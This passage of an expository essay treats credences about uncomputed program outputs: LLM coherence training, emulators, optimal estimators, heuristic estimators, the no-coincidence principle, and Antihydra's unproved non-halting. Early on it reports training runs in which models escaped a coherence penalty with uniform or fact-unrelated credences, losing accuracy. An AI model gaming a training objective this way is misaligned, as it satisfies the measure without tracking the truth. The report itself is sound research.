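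The first experiment measured four small models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on negations, paraphrases and simple inferences. Dragonevskiy had planned to abandon the project if the median guaranteed profit was below 0.05 per unit staked for every model. The medians ranged from 0 to 0.024, so this condition was met. But a later analysis found larger profits from bets that compared a Russian yes-or-no question with an English true-or-false version. These profits averaged 0.151 for the smallest model, 0.021 for a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family and 0.064 for the 7-billion-parameter model. The largest model was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities but not about the heights of mountains or the lengths of rivers.

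Dragonevskiy then registered new tests and trained the smallest model to answer factual questions while penalising it by the profit of the best available trader. This nearly eliminated incoherence about negation, but two of the four runs stopped tracking the truth, and their accuracy on chains of reasoning fell to chance. The model could escape the penalty by giving every claim a credence of 0.5, or by being consistently confident in answers unrelated to the facts. In logical induction, the deductive process prevents this because it eventually reveals which shares pay. The next experiment added something similar, a penalty for the squared error of the model's credences in claims of known truth. The table gives the guaranteed profits on new material after each kind of training:

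| Training | Negation (median) | Between question formats (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Factual questions only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Questions and truth penalty | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Questions, truth penalty and trader | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

The truth penalty accounts for part of the improvement on negation, but only the trader reduced incoherence between formats. Factual accuracy was 84.8% with the trader and the truth penalty, and 83.2% with training on questions alone. Eight of the ten runs with the trader passed the stability test. In another experiment, the trader was a small neural network that had to find profitable bets among decoys. It learned to put about 75% of its budget on genuine bets, up from 50%, and training against it worked about as well.

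The method was less reliable on the 7-billion-parameter model. Profits from negation fell to zero, but those between formats fell from 0.059 to 0.030, just short of Dragonevskiy's target of a twofold reduction, and one of the four runs fell to 51% accuracy on facts. Even before training, this model had credences close to 0 or 1 on most questions. A model with such extreme credences can pass many coherence tests while being wrong, so its low scores in the first experiment are partly a sign of overconfidence. For example, a holder with credence 0.97 that the trillionth centre cell is black and 0.03 that it is white would pass the negation test whichever colour the cell is.

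## 2016 to 2025: estimating an output without running the program

Logical induction guarantees good credences eventually, but someone with the Rule 30 program may need a credence for the trillionth centre cell today. Statisticians and engineers have long faced a similar problem with slow programs, and they estimate the missing outputs from a few completed runs. Since 2016, other researchers have tried to define what makes such an estimate good and to derive estimates from the program's text.

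### A function known at two points

In *Bayesian Numerical Analysis* (1988), the statistician Persi Diaconis gave a complicated formula for a function and asked what it means to know the function. The formula determines the function's average over the interval from 0 to 1, but nobody can tell what that average is just by looking at the formula. Diaconis treated the uncomputed values as uncertain, with a prior that each computed value would update. He traced the idea to Henri Poincaré in the nineteenth century.

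One simple prior is *Brownian motion*, which models the path of a particle that random collisions push about. Under this prior, the function's change over an interval follows a normal distribution with mean 0. Its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, equals the length of the interval. Changes over separate intervals are independent. Suppose someone has computed that f(0) = 2 and f(1) = 6, and wants to estimate f(1/2):

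1. Starting from 0, f(1/2) is 2 plus a random change with variance 1/2.
2. Working back from 1, f(1/2) is 6 minus a random change with variance 1/2.
3. These are two independent and equally reliable estimates. Combining them gives their average, 4, and half the variance, 1/4.

The mean is therefore halfway between the two known values, and f(1/2) has about a 95% chance of lying between 3 and 5. The variance would still be 1/4 if the known values were 2 and 600, which suggests that this prior allows too little movement for some functions. In practice, statisticians estimate the amount of movement from the known values.

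Computing f(1/2) would remove the uncertainty there and leave a variance of 1/8 at the points 1/4 and 3/4. The mean follows straight lines between the known points, so the trapezium rule gives the estimate of the function's average. The prior adds a measure of the likely error. With ten equal intervals, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of the estimated average is about 0.03.

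### Emulators

Statisticians use the same idea for *simulators*, programs that model a real process such as groundwater flow. A single run can take hours, and finding out how the output depends on uncertain inputs can take a million runs. O'Hagan's *Bayesian Analysis of Computer Code Outputs* (2004) describes a faster substitute called an *emulator*, which gives a probability distribution for the output at any input. If the simulator has already run at that input, the emulator should return the known output with no uncertainty. At other inputs, it should give a plausible estimate and a realistic margin of error.

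O'Hagan's emulators assume that the output varies smoothly with the inputs, so each run also gives information about nearby inputs. A few hundred runs can then be as accurate as hundreds of thousands of randomly chosen ones. It also helps that most inputs usually have little effect. Two hundred runs cover a space of 25 inputs very thinly, but they may be enough if only five of the inputs matter much. Users check an emulator by running the simulator at new inputs and seeing whether the results fall within the predicted margins.

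*Code uncertainty* is uncertainty about the output of a run that nobody has carried out, as mogp-emulator's *Definition of Term* explains. It is the only uncertainty the program's holder has. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, aimed to include every source of uncertainty in their predictions about the real world, including *model inadequacy*, the difference between the real process and what the simulator outputs when given the true inputs. They tested their method on data from a release of radiation at Tomsk.

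Emulators nevertheless work poorly for Rule 30. Suppose the input is the row number and the output is the colour of the centre cell. The colour in one row seems to provide no information about the colour in the next, so an emulator has no smooth pattern to fit. An emulator fitted to the first billion rows would give a probability of about 0.5 that the centre cell is black in the trillionth, based only on how often it had been black before. A smooth emulator would also give about 0.5 for the second cell from the right, because it uses the program's outputs and ignores the program's text.

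### Errors that no fast test can find

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, considers a reasoner with limited computing resources. For such a reasoner, the answer to a hard question has an expected value even though logic has already fixed the answer. The theory, later developed further by Kosoy and Alexander Appel, defines the best estimates this reasoner could have. It applies to families of questions drawn at random, such as the colour of the centre cell in a randomly chosen row whose number has n digits.

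Let f(x) be the correct answer to question x, with 1 for black and 0 for white. Let P(x) be the estimate given by a polynomial-time program P. A test is another polynomial-time program S, which can look at the question and the estimate and outputs a number from −1 to 1. Roughly, P is *optimal* if, for every such test,

average of (f(x) − P(x)) × S(x) approaches 0 as n grows

Suppose that P always returns 0.5, but that some fast method can pick out a tenth of the rows in which 60% of the centre cells are black. A test that outputs 1 for those rows and 0 for the rest gives an average of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for every n, so P is not optimal. An estimate of 0.5 fails more clearly for the second cell from the right, which is black in odd-numbered rows, because a test that outputs 1 for odd rows and 0 for even ones gives an average of 0.25.

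An estimator that passes every test also has the lowest average squared error that a fast program can achieve, apart from a difference that vanishes as n grows. If some test S gave an average of c, changing the estimate from P(x) to P(x) + c × S(x) would lower the average squared error by at least c², and the program would still be fast.

The tests resemble the weightings in logical induction, but here the estimator must also be fast. Kosoy proves that optimal estimators exist in some settings. The definition, like the logical induction criterion, doesn't determine the estimate for any single row.

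The best estimates also depend on the distribution of questions. An estimator could be optimal for random rows but useless for rows numbered by powers of ten, because those rows make up a vanishing share of the total. Andrew MacFie's *Plausibility and Probability in Deductive Reasoning* (2017) likewise combines probability with the theory of algorithms to define fair bets on unproved statements. MacFie concludes that any such account would be partly subjective.

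### Assuming no relation until one turns up

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from a habit mathematicians already have, the *presumption of independence*. If they have estimates for P(A) and P(B) but know nothing about how A and B are related, they estimate P(A and B) as P(A) × P(B), and revise this if they discover a relation. Terence Tao stated essentially the same rule in 2012.

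For example, about one in ln N of the numbers up to N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. If x and x + 2 were prime independently of each other, there would be about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes up to N that differ by 2. But if x is a prime above 2, x + 2 must be odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Together with similar corrections for other divisors, this raises the estimate by about 30%. The same independence assumption also gives about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes that differ by 1, but noticing that one number in each pair is even reduces this estimate to a single pair, 2 and 3.

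The method also works on programs. SHA-256 is a public program that turns an input into 256 bits. Nobody could run it on all 2²⁵⁶ inputs of 256 bits to check whether any of them produces an output of all zeros. If the output bits behave like unrelated coin tosses, each input has a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of producing all zeros, and the chance that at least one does is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%. Someone who has the program can calculate this credence in a minute, with no earlier questions to learn from.

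Such an estimate can be badly wrong. For the equation a³ + b³ = c³, Christiano and colleagues' calculation treats sums of two cubes as unrelated to cubes. It gives a probability of 1 that the equation has a solution in positive whole numbers, and an expected total of about three solutions with a and b up to a million. A search of that range finds none, which would have a chance of about 5% if the calculation were right. In fact, a formula derives every large solution from a smaller one, so if there are no small solutions there are none at all, and discovering this changes the probability from 1 to 0.

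In a similar case, Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions in positive integers. The presumption of independence correctly predicts infinitely many, spaced very far apart. Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988, and the smallest solution has d = 422,481.

Christiano and colleagues stress that these probabilities don't account for relations that may have been overlooked. A probability of 1 for the cubic equation was the best guess given the relations noticed so far and did not mean that a revision was unlikely.

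### Rule 110 from a random row

Rule 110, like Rule 30, is one of 256 rules of the same type. A cell becomes black if it or its right neighbour is black, unless the cell and both its neighbours are black. Suppose a separate coin toss determines the colour of each cell in row 0. Five of the eight possible triples produce a black cell, so each cell in row 1 is black with probability exactly 5/8.

To estimate row 2, presume that the cells in row 1 are independent. The chance that the cell or its right neighbour is black is 5/8 + 5/8 − 25/64, where the last term avoids counting cases in which both are black twice. Then subtract the chance that all three cells are black:

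5/8 + 5/8 − 25/64 − 125/512 = 315/512, or about 0.615

The exact answer depends on five neighbouring cells in row 0. Of their 32 equally likely arrangements, 17 lead to a black cell in row 2, so the true probability is 17/32, or about 0.531.

The estimate is too high because neighbouring cells in row 1 are related. Each depends on three cells of row 0, and they share two of these. The table gives the chances for two neighbours in row 1, depending on the cells they share:

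| Shared cells in row 0 | Left one black | Right one black | Both black |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, white | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| White, black | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Black, white | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Black, black | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Average | 5/8 | 5/8 | 7/16 |

Two neighbours are therefore both black with probability 7/16 (0.438), whereas independence would give 25/64 (0.391). Three adjacent cells are all black with probability 9/32, instead of 125/512. The calculation subtracts both probabilities, so assuming independence underestimates them and makes the result too high. The correct values give 5/8 + 5/8 − 7/16 − 9/32 = 17/32.

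An estimator can also correct the error in stages. The *covariance* of two cells is the probability that both are black minus the product of their separate probabilities. It is 3/64 for neighbours and −1/64 for cells two apart. Christiano and colleagues suggest a default for someone who knows how each pair is related but has not examined all three cells together, which is to presume that there is no further three-way relation. The chance that all three are black is then

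(5/8)³ + 5/8 × (3/64 + 3/64 − 1/64) = 150/512

Using this value and the correct one for neighbours gives 266/512 for row 2, or about 0.520. Accounting for pairs removes most of the error, and the small remainder comes from a three-way relation.

For row 2, listing all the cases is easier. But the list quadruples with each row, from 32 cases for row 2 to about two million for row 10 and 2²⁰¹ for row 100. The simple estimate takes only a few multiplications per row.

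### The same method on Rule 30

For Rule 30 started from a random row, the presumption of independence gives exactly the right answer. The rule combines the left neighbour with the other two cells by XOR, so whatever colours those two have, one colour of the left neighbour makes the new cell black and the other makes it white. The chance of black therefore stays at 1/2. The cells in each new row are also fully independent of one another. For any pattern in the new row, one can choose the two rightmost cells above it freely and then work out the others from right to left, so every pattern of a given length arises in exactly four ways.

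The holder's row 0 has a single black cell, so the holder can only presume that cells are independent, but this presumption still leads to a definite credence. Suppose the holder gives every cell in some distant row a credence of 0.97 of being black and presumes that the cells are independent. The rule then requires a credence of 0.03 for each cell in the next row. Further applications give 0.09, 0.23, 0.45 and 0.52, and the values settle at 0.5. Any other starting credence strictly between 0 and 1 also leads to 0.5. The holder can therefore reject 0.97 as a general credence for distant cells by applying the rule a few times, without counting black cells or waiting for a market to converge.

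But the calculation assumes that the holder has overlooked nothing important. It also gives 0.5 for the second cell from the right, until the holder notices that this cell alternates. Someone may yet find a similar argument about the centre cell.

The presumption can also support near-certainty about infinitely many rows at once. Consider the claim that, for every N above 100, more than 1% of the first N centre cells are black. If the cells behave like coin tosses, the chance that this is false is below 10⁻²⁸. Christiano and colleagues discuss claims of this form and suspect that many of them are true but have no proof, because a proof would have to use some structure in the sequence and there may be none. (Researchers argue in a similar way that Antihydra never halts.)

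### Requirements for a general estimator

In these examples, a person decided which relations to look for. Christiano and colleagues want a program that can weigh any such argument, which they call a *heuristic estimator*. A program that checks proofs gives no verdict on a statement until someone supplies a valid proof or disproof. A heuristic estimator would take a quantity and any set of arguments about it, and always return a best guess. They want it to meet six requirements:

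- Its estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Its estimates are linear, so the estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates.
- It respects proofs. If someone supplies a proof that a quantity is at least 0, the estimate is at least 0.
- Irrelevant arguments do not change the estimate.
- Neither does repeating or reordering the arguments.
- It presumes that two quantities are independent if no argument gives a reason to think them related.

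In 2022 they knew of no estimator that met all six requirements. Their best candidate extends the method that gave 0.520 for Rule 110. It tracks the relations that the arguments point out and treats the rest as zero. The candidate meets every requirement except respect for proofs.

They illustrate the failure with three quantities, X, Y and Z. Each has mean 0 and variance 1. The covariance of X and Y is 0.9, and so is that of Y and Z, but no argument mentions X and Z. (For quantities with mean 0, covariance is the average of their product.) The average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is

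1 + 4 + 1 − 4 × 0.9 − 4 × 0.9 + 2 × (covariance of X and Z)

The candidate treats the missing covariance as 0 and returns −1.2. A square is never negative, so this estimate must be wrong. Raising it to 0 would make it consistent with the proof but break linearity, since the estimates of the separate terms would still add up to −1.2. It would also discard the information in the known covariances.

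A better default here is that X and Z are related only through Y. Their covariance is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the estimate becomes 0.42. Christiano and colleagues could fill gaps like this in the pairwise relations in polynomial time, but they knew of no way to fill gaps in the relations among larger groups without an exponential slowdown. Linearity, respect for proofs and speed conflict in the methods they have tried, but they have not shown that the six requirements contradict one another.

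They deliberately omitted another attractive requirement, that each new argument should bring the estimate closer to the truth. Suppose A, B and C are each either 1 or −1, and the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A is 1 should raise the estimate to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, so the valid proof makes the estimate worse. Someone could therefore push the estimate away from the truth by choosing which proofs to present.

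*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it could tell that an estimate was probably 0.1 too low, it should already have raised the estimate. This condition is close to Kosoy's, but it concerns what the estimator can work out from the arguments it has, so it could apply to a single question.

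Logical induction is no substitute for such an estimator. Christiano and colleagues point out that a logical inductor would not change the probability it assigns to a statement in response to a good heuristic argument until similar arguments had succeeded many times. They also distinguish heuristic arguments from random sampling. If a program outputs 1 on a thousand random inputs, that is stronger evidence that it nearly always outputs 1 than most heuristic arguments provide, but it doesn't show why. Sampling would also need about 2²⁵⁶ runs to tell a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹².

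### Coincidences and reasons

Presuming independence is safest if important relations always have a reason that someone could find. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that when an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of pi were 3s, for example, there ought to be an explanation, even if it fell short of a proof. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes divided by 4 leave a remainder of 3 slightly more often than a remainder of 1, and mathematicians eventually found a heuristic explanation.

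In 2025, the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turned Gowers's idea into a precise conjecture about circuits. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of logic gates, and it is *reversible* if every gate's operation can be undone, so different inputs always give different outputs. The conjecture is about reversible circuits with 3n input bits and 3n output bits, and the coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

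When n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit shuffled its inputs at random, each of these would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ended in ten zeros, so we would expect about a thousand such outputs. The chance of getting none is roughly 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. A circuit that flips every bit does give none, for the obvious reason that it turns the ten final zeros into ones.

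The conjecture is that some polynomial-time program, the *verifier*, can recognise such reasons. Every circuit with the property has a polynomial-length hint that makes the verifier accept, while 99% of random circuits have no such hint.

The verifier must be allowed some mistakes. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest. Then, with probability about 1/e, no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros, just by luck. Some such circuits have the property and others do not, and the verifier may have to accept both. If it had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, the widely doubted claim that every tautology has a short proof.

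The Alignment Research Center first based the conjecture on a simpler coincidence, in which a circuit outputs 1 on every input. But a verifier could test this without an explanation by trying a few random inputs, and many kinds of random circuit give a constant output anyway. The researchers are willing to revise the current version if someone finds a similar trick. They also think the conjecture, if true, is probably impossible to prove from the standard axioms of mathematics, because a proof would have to rule out every circuit that has the property by chance.

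The principle allows some unusual facts to have no explanation. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the centre, gives the example of possibilities that take 10 bits to describe and each have a 1% chance. There are 1,024 such descriptions, so about ten of the possibilities should happen by chance, and only a much larger number would need explaining.

Wolfram's count for Rule 30 needs no explanation by this standard. Among the first billion centre cells, the number of black ones exceeds half by 25,038. A billion fair coin tosses would miss an even split by at least that much about one time in nine. If 51% of the cells had been black, the excess would have been more than 600 standard deviations, and the holder of the program would have had good reason to search the rule for a cause. For the trillionth cell, black and white would be equally unsurprising, so the principle gives no reason to expect an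 explanation of its colour that is shorter than the run itself.

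## 2024 to 2026: belief about a program whose fate is unproved

Anyone who runs Rule 30 long enough will learn the colour of the trillionth centre cell, but no run can show that a program never halts. Since 2024 researchers have had a very small example in Antihydra, a six-state Turing machine. They are almost certain that it never halts, but nobody has proved it.

### The longest run that ends

In 1962 Tibor Radó asked how long a Turing machine with n states can run before halting if it starts on a tape of all 0s. The longest such run is the *busy beaver number* BB(n). In principle, one can find BB(n) by listing every n-state machine, discarding those that never halt and timing the rest, as Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* explains. The first five values are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870. The Busy Beaver Challenge, an online group of mostly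 amateur mathematicians, established the fifth in 2024.

The difficulty is knowing which machines to discard. In *Busy Beaver Updates*, Aaronson imagines an observer running all the n-state machines in parallel. Once the last machine that will ever halt has done so, the observer has the correct value of BB(n) but doesn't know it is correct, because for all the observer knows, a machine still running might halt later.

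On 28 June 2024 a contributor known as mxdys reported Antihydra, a six-state machine that behaved irregularly. This is its complete table, where L and R mean that the machine moves one cell left or right after writing.

| State | If it reads 0 | If it reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Write 1, R, go to B | Write 1, R, stay in A |
| B | Write 0, L, go to C | Write 1, L, go to E |
| C | Write 1, L, go to D | Write 1, L, stay in C |
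| D | Write 1, L, go to A | Write 0, L, go to B |
| E | Write 1, L, go to F | Write 1, R, stay in E |
| F | Halt | Write 0, R, go to A |

Another contributor, Racheline, soon worked out what the machine computes. It stores two numbers on the tape as blocks of 1s. By repeatedly taking two 1s from one block and adding three to another, it multiplies by 3/2. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* proves that the whole table amounts to this procedure:

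1. Start with the number 8 and a counter at 0.
2. If the number is even, add 2 to the counter. If it is odd, subtract 1.
3. Halt if the counter has fallen below 0.
4. Otherwise multiply the number by 3/2, round down and return to step 2.

The machine therefore halts only if odd terms at some point outnumber even ones by more than two to one.

### The odds of halting

Suppose that the terms are odd or even as if by the toss of a fair coin. Let r be the chance that the counter ever falls one level below where it is now. Half the time it falls at once. Otherwise it rises two levels and must then fall three, which has a chance of r × r × r. So

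r = 1/2 + r³/2

The solutions of this equation between 0 and 1 are 1 and (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. The counter gains half a point per term on average, so it tends to climb and may never come back down, which rules out r = 1. The machine halts from a counter of c only if the counter falls by c + 1 points, and the chance of this is 0.618 to the power c + 1.

| Term | Counter afterwards | Chance of ever halting |
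|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 61.8% |
| 8 | 2 | 23.6% |
| 12 | 4 | 9.0% |
| 18 | 6 | 3.4% |
| 27 | 5 | 5.6% |
| 40 | 7 | 2.1% |
| 60 | 9 | 0.8% |
| 90 | 11 | 0.3% |
| 135 | 10 | 0.5% |

Someone who knew the procedure but had seen no terms would have expected Antihydra to halt. After seeing the first eight terms, they would have expected it to run forever. The longest simulation so far covers 2³⁸ terms, about 275 billion, and the counter has passed 2³⁷, about 137 billion. BusyBeaverWiki puts the remaining chance of halting below 10 to the power −28,723,042,564. The mathematician John Conway coined "probviously" for conclusions like this, which seem obvious from probability but are unproved.

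The simulation could go this far because Antihydra has a shortcut, though no one knows of one for Rule 30's centre column. Whether each of the next t terms is odd or even depends only on the last t binary digits of the current term. A computer can work through those digits separately, then multiply the rest of the number by 3ᵗ in a single operation. The last term simulated has about 48 billion decimal digits, and BusyBeaverWiki's *TYBR*, a review of the group's work in 2025, identifies memory as the main obstacle to going further.

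The same fact gives some support to the assumption about coins. Each of the 2ᵗ possible endings leads to a different pattern of odd and even over the next t terms. If coin tosses had chosen the binary digits of the starting number, the pattern would be exactly as random as the tosses, much as Rule 30 stays perfectly random when its first row is random. But Antihydra starts from 8, which is 1000 in binary, so the argument covers only the first four terms. After that, the holder has to presume that 8 is a typical starting number.

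A proof would only need to show that, at every point in the sequence, at least a third of the terms so far are even. Mathematicians can't yet show this, because they know very little about how the powers of 3/2 behave. BusyBeaverWiki connects the question to Kurt Mahler's long-standing problem about the fractional parts of a number multiplied by successive powers of 3/2. The question also resembles the Collatz conjecture, which concerns repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number x with 3x + 1. Brubaker stresses in *Why Busy Beaver Hunters Fear the Antihydra* that the resemblance is loose and that solving one problem would not automatically solve the other.

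### The search in late 2026

Antihydra was still unsolved in late 2026, but the list of undecided six-state machines had become much shorter. The group began 2025 with 3,571 and ended it with 1,326. In September 2026 the number fell from 964 to 797, a drop that BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) attributes largely to AI solvers. On 30 October it was 608, counting equivalent machines once.

Some of the remaining machines are *Cryptids*, whose behaviour researchers understand well enough to reduce it to a hard mathematical problem like Antihydra's. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* lists nearly all of these as either probviously halting or probviously non-halting. If a machine halts, running it for long enough would confirm that, but if Antihydra never halts, there may be no proof that it doesn't.

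One Cryptid fits neither group. Researchers estimate that it has a 2/5 chance of halting and a 3/5 chance of settling into a pattern that repeats forever as it moves along the tape. The machine's transition table determines the outcome, but the best credence a holder of the table can have that it halts is 0.4. Nobody would say that a holder who guessed correctly knew the outcome. It is less clear whether a holder who correctly predicts Antihydra's outcome knows it.

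Calling a machine a Cryptid is also a judgement about difficulty, and it can be wrong. Racheline analysed a probable Cryptid in May 2025. In February 2026, another contributor used an existing program to show that the machine never halts, according to its BusyBeaverWiki page.

### Is the belief justified?

Alan Baker, in *Is There a Problem of Induction for Mathematics?* (2007), argues that checking many cases of a claim about all numbers gives no good reason to believe it. A thousand observed ravens may be a fair sample of all ravens, but numbers checked in order are a biased sample, because each is tiny compared with nearly all other numbers, and size often matters in mathematics. Baker's main example is Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. He thinks mathematicians are right to be confident of it, mainly because larger even numbers tend to have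 more such sums, not because it has held in so many cases.

Baker's objection would be strong if the only evidence about Antihydra were that it has not halted yet, since the same could be true of a program that counts to 10¹⁰⁰ and stops. But the case that Antihydra never halts resembles the better argument for Goldbach's conjecture. Antihydra was most likely to halt early, when a short run of odd terms could have ended the computation. Halting would now take at least 137 billion more terms, and if it took only that many, they would all have to be odd. The bias in the sample therefore strengthens the argument, provided that the later terms don't become mostly odd, which is again a claim about infinitely many terms.

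Whether such a belief could amount to knowledge is disputed. Mathematicians generally say that they don't know a statement until someone has proved it, but Alexander Paseau argues in *Knowledge of Mathematics without Proof* (2015) that evidence short of proof can give knowledge of mathematics. He also argues that some of what mathematicians regard as knowledge by deduction already depends on such evidence. For example, a mathematician who relies on a published theorem has often not checked the proof and trusts that the referees did.

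Lotteries suggest that very high probability isn't enough for knowledge, but they don't show that someone who holds Antihydra's program fails to know that it never halts. A person with one ticket in a lottery of ten million seems not to know that it will lose, however confident they are. But some ticket has to win, and each is in the same position as the others, whereas nothing requires some machine like Antihydra to halt. There are fewer than 10¹⁸ six-state machines, so even if every one had Antihydra's estimated odds of halting, the chance that any would halt would be negligible. Knowledge does require truth, so if Antihydra halts, the program's holder only had a reasonable belief.

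Don Fallis made a related case for probabilistic proofs in 1997. To test whether a large number is prime, a computer can pick another number at random and do a quick calculation with it. A prime always passes this test, but a composite number passes at most a quarter of the time. The chance that a composite number passes 50 independent tests is below 10⁻³⁰. Mathematicians don't accept this as a proof of primality, yet they accept long and complicated proofs that are much more likely to contain a mistake. Fallis found no good epistemic reason to treat the two differently.

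Kenny Easwaran's reason, in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (2009), is that an expert can become convinced by an ordinary proof by following its steps, without trusting its author, whereas the published list of 50 test numbers is convincing only if the author chose them at random. An author who wanted to mislead could have searched for 50 numbers that pass. Fallis might answer that the reader can run the test again with new random numbers. That would convince the reader, but the reader's list would be no more convincing to the next person.

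The argument about Antihydra doesn't have this fault, since it involves no random choices and anyone with enough memory can repeat the simulation. However, it has no proven limit on error like the primality test's 10⁻³⁰, which follows from a theorem that a composite number fails the test at least three-quarters of the time. The tiny estimated chance of halting assumes that Antihydra's terms behave like coin tosses, which no theorem guarantees, so Fallis's defence of probabilistic proofs doesn't justify the holder in relying on that estimate.

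### How often mathematicians have been wrong

The holder therefore needs some idea of how reliable this kind of reasoning has been. The Mertens conjecture is a well-known warning. It assigns each whole number the value +1 if the number is 1 or a product of an even number of different primes, −1 if it is a product of an odd number of different primes, and 0 if some prime divides it more than once. M(n) is the sum of these values from 1 to n. In 1897 Franz Mertens conjectured that M(n) stays between −√n and √n for every n above 1. The bound has held at every n anyone has checked, but in 1985 Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved that it fails for some n, without finding a particular one.

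Someone who had treated the values as coin tosses would have predicted the failure, because a sum of random +1s and −1s is sure to go beyond √n again and again. The coin-toss argument gave the right answer where the checked cases misled people, but it was badly wrong about the details. Allowing for the zeros, it implies that the sum should be outside Mertens's limits about a fifth of the time, whereas M(n) stays inside them everywhere it has been computed. The argument ignores relations among the values that keep the sum unusually small.

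The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the same sum, M(n), eventually stays below any fixed power of n greater than n^0.5. A sum of coin tosses does this with probability 1, so the argument against Mertens's conjecture also supports the Riemann hypothesis. Most mathematicians believed the hypothesis for many decades because of evidence of this kind and large numbers of checked cases, and the proof of November 2026 showed that they were right.

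This was also a question about whether particular programs halt. Aaronson's *Three announcements* describes a 744-state Turing machine that halts if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. In September 2026 Joseph Shunia published one with 120 states. Two months later, anyone who had its table and trusted Shunia's construction could learn from the proof that it never halts. The table had not changed, and they would have learned almost nothing by running the machine for those two months.

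Other beliefs were disproved in 2026. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that among n points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than n. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved this, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* By July a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions had also been found with the AI model Fable. The conjecture gives a simple condition under which a polynomial map should have a polynomial inverse. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is very quick to verify but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. A long failure to find counterexamples is weak evidence for a conjecture if the searches would probably have missed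 them.

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder counted how the 300 most-discussed open problems had been resolved. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the results produced by AI and a quarter of those produced by people in the previous decade. A holder who knew only that Antihydra posed a well-known open problem might therefore start with a credence of about 0.2 in the less expected answer. This is a rough guide at best, because some of the counterexamples may not have surprised mathematicians and the problems still unresolved could turn out differently. Most important, the count combines conjectures supported by a probabilistic argument with conjectures that have no such support.

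By 2020 researchers had reportedly reduced the five-state busy beaver machines to 25 undecided cases, and their default guess that none of these would halt was right. However, the search can also turn up unlikely runs. Brubaker describes the arithmetic of the longest-running five-state machine that halts, which stops when a certain number leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 3. If remainders were random, it would typically halt at about the third check, but it lasts until the fifteenth. The chance of surviving the first 14 checks is about 1 in 290, but such a run is unsurprising for a machine that researchers picked from millions because it ran the longest. This kind of selection can't explain odds like Antihydra's, but it matters for machines whose odds are one in a few hundred.

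A holder who has considered all this should be very confident that Antihydra never halts, though much less confident than the calculation suggests. Suppose it gives a chance of 1 in 10,000 to some undiscovered relation that will eventually make most terms odd and bring the counter below 0. Its credence that the machine halts is then also about 1 in 10,000, because the chance of halting through bad luck with fair coins is negligible. Doubling the length of the simulation would make bad luck enormously less likely but hardly affect the chance of such a relation. The figure of 1 in 10,000 is a judgement, and the record of past conjectures is too mixed to fix it precisely.

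That record also gives little reason to think that Antihydra will stay unsolved. *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* (Gasarch, 2026) discusses how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points one unit apart match. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey used a network of 1,581 points to prove that at least five are needed, up from four. OpenAI's proof that at least six are needed is based on colourings whose regions have well-defined areas in a weak sense, although Gasarch had assumed that it came from searching for a larger network.

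### Machines that set theory cannot decide

For some machines, the holder will never get a proof from the usual axioms of whether the machine halts. Most mathematicians accept that their proofs could in principle be written out in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), usually with the axiom of choice, which makes no difference to questions about halting. One such machine lists every possible proof in ZF and halts if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. It runs forever if and only if ZF is consistent. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so if ZF is consistent, it can't prove that the machine never halts. If ZF proves no false statements about halting, it can't prove that the machine halts either.

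Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, constructed the first explicit machine whose behavior ZF can't decide. It had 7,910 states and relied on a result of Harvey Friedman's with no published proof. Stefan O'Rear then built machines that search directly for a contradiction in ZF, and within a month he had one with 748 states. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists the later records. Andrew Wade reached 432 states in August 2025. Between 11 and 21 October 2026, four people, most of them working with AI models, reduced the number to 335, 254, 230 and then 215. ZF therefore can't determine BB(215), although it can determine BB(5). Aaronson has conjectured that ZF's limit comes at 20 states or fewer.

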